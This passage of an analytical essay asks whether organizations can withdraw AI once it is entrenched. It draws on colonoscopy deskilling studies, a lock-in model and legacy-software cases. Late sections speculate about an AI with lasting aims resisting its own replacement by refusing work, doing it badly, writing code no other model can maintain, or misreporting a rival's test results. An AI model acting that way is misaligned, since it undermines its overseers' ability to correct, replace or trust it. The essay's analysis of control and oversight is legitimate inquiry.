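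Slow adoption preserves manual fallback for a time, because the people who know the work are still employed. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan discussed an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, who found American unemployment below 5 percent and employment still rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. But total employment is a poor measure of fallback. If a firm keeps its experienced staff but stops training new ones, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment", employment statistics don't show the problem until the experienced staff retire.

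### Skill loss among endoscopists

In many uses of AI, the AI makes a suggestion and a person decides. In principle, an organization can easily remove such a system, because the person was doing the job all along. But the person may do it less well after getting used to the advice. Bainbridge predicted this for automated factories, and some of the first measurements for AI come from doctors.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The clinics used it only on some days, which allowed a comparison of examinations done without AI in the three months before and the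 three months after it was introduced. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before they had the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648. If the two groups of patients were alike, this drop of six percentage points means the doctors found no adenoma in about one patient in 17 in whom they would previously have found one. The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and paid less attention without it.

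The two groups of patients probably differed slightly. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on 1 January 2022, so the clinics had room for more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may simply have been busier. The later patients were also slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The two clinics with the highest rates at the start fell furthest, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. The study had only three months of data and one AI product, so others need to test its warning.

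On the days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, about three points more than on days without it in the same period. But that rate was about three points lower than before the software arrived, although this difference could be chance. An organization that compares AI-assisted work only with the unassisted work of employees who have grown used to AI can therefore mistake dependence for usefulness.

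Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to testing removal itself. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with it, and after the researchers removed it. The measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least five millimeters across.

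| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither the less experienced doctors nor the experienced ones did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it arrived. Only the less experienced doctors benefited from the software while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors lost skill only while they were switching between days with and without AI, and that such an effect may wear off after removal. Their own trial is also limited, because some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14, and the mix of patients changed.

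The Norwegian result is encouraging for an organization that wants to withdraw an AI adviser after a year or two. It is weak evidence about withdrawal after 20 years, because all the doctors in both studies had learned the job without AI, and Bainbridge's worry was about the next generation, who would not have. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. At least in medicine, the evidence does not yet support the claim that AI is making professionals unable to work without it.

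### The company that withdraws alone

Competition might keep an organization from removing AI even if its staff could still do the work by hand. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make faster and better business decisions than people, to work without rest, and to face fewer rules than human labor does. A company that gave up AI while its rivals kept it would have higher costs and might go out of business.

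*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) turns the problem into a formula, adapted from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technological lock-in. The benefit to each user of AI is

U = P(n) / C + r × n

where n is the number of users, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r is what each user gains for every other user, for instance because they can all exchange files. Quality P falls as n rises, because people who hand over all their work stop catching errors and eventually lose the ability to.

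In an invented example, an industry has 100 firms. Work done without AI has a quality of 95 and takes 2 units of effort, so it is worth 47.5. AI halves the effort to 1 unit. Quality with AI starts at 90 and drops by 0.3 for each firm that adopts it, and r is 0.1. The first firm to adopt gets a benefit of almost 90. When all 100 have adopted, quality is down to 60 and each firm's benefit is 70. That is still far more than 47.5, so no firm goes back, even though customers now receive work of quality 60 instead of 95. If staff have lost practice and could manage a quality of only 70 by hand, going back would be worth only 35.

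If quality fell twice as fast, the last 15 firms would do better to stay out, and only their staff would still know how to do the work. The outcome depends on how quickly quality falls and how soon customers notice, and nobody has measured either for a whole industry. The formula still shows how each firm can make a sensible choice while the industry loses its fallback.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds the process up and almost none that slows it down, so in their account society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that in real history people organize, governments react and trends reverse. He borrows an image from Alex Roland, a historian of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk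 through it.

This is a fair criticism of the forecast, and regulators can change the incentives for every firm at once, as the EU did when it required banks to have exit plans. Resistance is less effective at shortening an exit that has already become long, as the public anger over Horizon showed. Jedlička himself lists lock-in among the forces that will shape what happens.

He also points out that expecting something can make it happen, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Entrenchment could work the same way. Managers who believe that AI is here for good will see no point in paying for manual practice or a second supplier, and after some years without either, their organizations will be unable to remove it.

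### Replacing one model and withdrawing all of them

The strongest evidence against step 3 is that organizations already change models often. Makers retire models within a year or two, customers adapt, and the Pentagon moved to other suppliers in about seven months. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that companies are less locked in to AI providers than to sellers of business software, because several providers offer comparable models and the company keeps its own code.

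Some of that freedom may shrink. The same paper notes that software vendors are building AI features into their products, which makes those products harder to leave. AI assistants also store what they learn about their users. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes people who, if they switched, would have to teach a new assistant everything again and would lose a record of private conversations that matters to them. It predicts that switching will become easier if the law lets users take that history to another provider. A company whose assistant has five years of notes on its customers would have a similar reason to stay, and would also benefit from being able to export the notes.

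All of this concerns switching from one model to another. If every advanced model were withdrawn, the only substitute would be people. The company with 40 automated tasks needed about half of one engineer's year to change models. If it had to stop using AI instead, and each task had once occupied two employees who had since left, it would need to recruit and train 80 people. It would fail the outage test unless its customers could wait for months.

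One company in that position could hire from its rivals, but a whole economy could not, because every employer would be looking for the same people at once. American telephone companies had this problem on a small scale when they all needed the same tower crews to meet a single deadline. If every firm in a country withdrew its AI, none would lose customers to a domestic competitor that kept using it, but they could still lose customers to foreign ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to fear falling behind one another just as companies do.

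Governments would also find such a withdrawal hard to enforce. Kapoor and Narayanan compare controlling AI with controlling nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck because its main techniques are public and rivals can catch up within months. They prefer to spread defenses across society so that it can absorb harm. Keeping people able to work without AI would fit that approach.

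If only the newest models were the problem, organizations could take the intermediate option of going back to older ones. Older models would do part of the work the newer ones did, but someone would need to have kept them running, and developers usually shut old models down. Open-weight models would be the most likely to still be available.

None of the seven cases involved giving up a whole kind of technology. TSB, for example, moved from one banking platform to another and never considered running the bank on paper. The cases therefore suggest that withdrawing AI generally would be harder than any removal described so far, but they don't show how much harder.

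### Stopping for an hour and removing for good

The claim that somebody can always switch AI off is usually right in the short term, because owners can interrupt even a deeply entrenched system. TSB took its online banking down overnight during its failed launch, and Norsk Hydro cut its plants off from the network.

A short interruption is enough when staff can find and repair the fault within the tolerable outage. For example, if an AI agent is deleting the wrong files or acting for somebody who stole a password, staff can stop it, restore the files, change the password and restart it. An interruption helps much less if the fault is in the model itself, for example if its maker discovers that it gives subtly false answers on certain subjects. The owner then needs a different model, and without one must either restart a model it distrusts or go without. The Pentagon's change of model took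 about 440 times as long as the 12 hours that the US government allows for its essential functions.

Short stops can also give false confidence. If a company's invoices can wait two days, a two-hour shutdown of the AI that writes them doesn't show that the company can manage without it, because the work queues and the AI clears it afterwards. A useful drill has to last longer than the work can wait, so that people have to do the work themselves. Such drills are expensive, which is the main reason to expect that few companies will try them.

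### Being hard to remove and holding power

The comparison with old software breaks down at step 4, because the programs in the seven cases had no aims and did nothing to delay their own replacement. Any benefit from the dependence went to people and companies around the software, such as Broadcom and the few employees who understood obsolete programming languages. A system can be extremely hard to remove even if nobody wants it to stay. Horizon, for example, stayed in the branches even though its own supplier wanted to leave.

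An AI could use its position to its own advantage only if it had aims that lasted beyond its current task, knew how much the organization depended on it, and had some means of acting, such as refusing work, doing it badly, or writing code that no other model could maintain. An AI without aims of its own could run half the economy and be very hard to remove, yet have no more power than the tax agency's master file.

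Broadcom met all three conditions, so the VMware dispute is the nearest parallel to an AI with aims, with the AI in the place of Broadcom rather than VMware's software. But the parallel is loose. Broadcom's hold over its customers came from source code it legally owned, and an AI owns nothing. On the other hand, a Dutch court could force Broadcom to continue support by threatening a daily penalty, while no court can fine an AI.

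Whether AI systems have or will acquire such aims is a question about how companies train them. The history of legacy systems can't answer it, but does bear on a related dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people can control AI without first making sure that its aims match theirs, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Many of the limits they have in mind lie outside the AI, so a more capable model could not remove them by improving its own design. The AI Futures Project rejects the claim that such control is sufficient. The seven cases suggest a weakness in one important outside limit, the withdrawal of access. An organization can withdraw access only if it can bear the loss of the system, and entrenchment raises that loss year by year while the written rule allowing withdrawal stays the same.

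Kulveit and colleagues avoid the question of aims by arguing that people lose influence because companies and governments follow ordinary incentives. The legacy cases partly support this. The Post Office lost control of its own branch system through missed deadlines and failed projects, and no opponent planned it. But the argument also requires that organizations stop needing people. The legacy systems left their owners dependent on both software and staff, so these cases cannot show what happens when an organization depends on software alone.

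### Predictions and what would show them wrong

The cases support some fairly specific predictions about organizations that build AI into their work.

| Prediction | Support in the cases | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With rival models already approved and tested, an organization can change AI supplier within a year | The Pentagon took about seven months without that preparation | Several prepared organizations need more than two years, or the cost of each change keeps rising |
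| Once the people who did a job have gone, an organization cannot stop using AI for it at short notice | Norsk Hydro needed retired workers to show colleagues the old methods | Companies that automated a job five years earlier do it without AI for a week, at a level their customers accept |
| Removing AI with many connections to other systems takes longer than planned | Planned dates slipped in six of the seven cases | Most removals on a list that somebody drew up in advance finish on time |
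| Organizations keep using AI that they have called unsafe until a substitute is ready | The Pentagon used Claude during a war, and telephone companies got extra time to remove Huawei | Organizations in that position shut the AI down at once and accept the loss |

The first prediction is the most likely to go out of date, because it assumes that several companies will keep selling models of similar quality. If one company's models became much better than the rest, changing supplier would mean accepting worse work, and its customers would be in much the same position as VMware's. The evidence for the second prediction comes more from old factories than from AI, and the Norwegian trial is mild evidence against it for people who learned their job before AI arrived. A repeat of that trial with doctors who had used AI since their first week of training would be a much better test.

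The cases do not support calling entrenchment irreversible. Commonwealth Bank, TSB, Anexia and the Pentagon all decided to leave a system and did so. AI would be different only if it weakened people's ability to make and carry out such a decision. No accounting system has done this, but Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI will.

Step 4 needs a different kind of evidence, from AI systems themselves. A model that made its own replacement harder without being asked, for instance by misreporting a rival's results in a comparison, would support the step. It would count against the step if researchers repeatedly looked hard for such behavior in models that had information showing their users depended on them, and found none.
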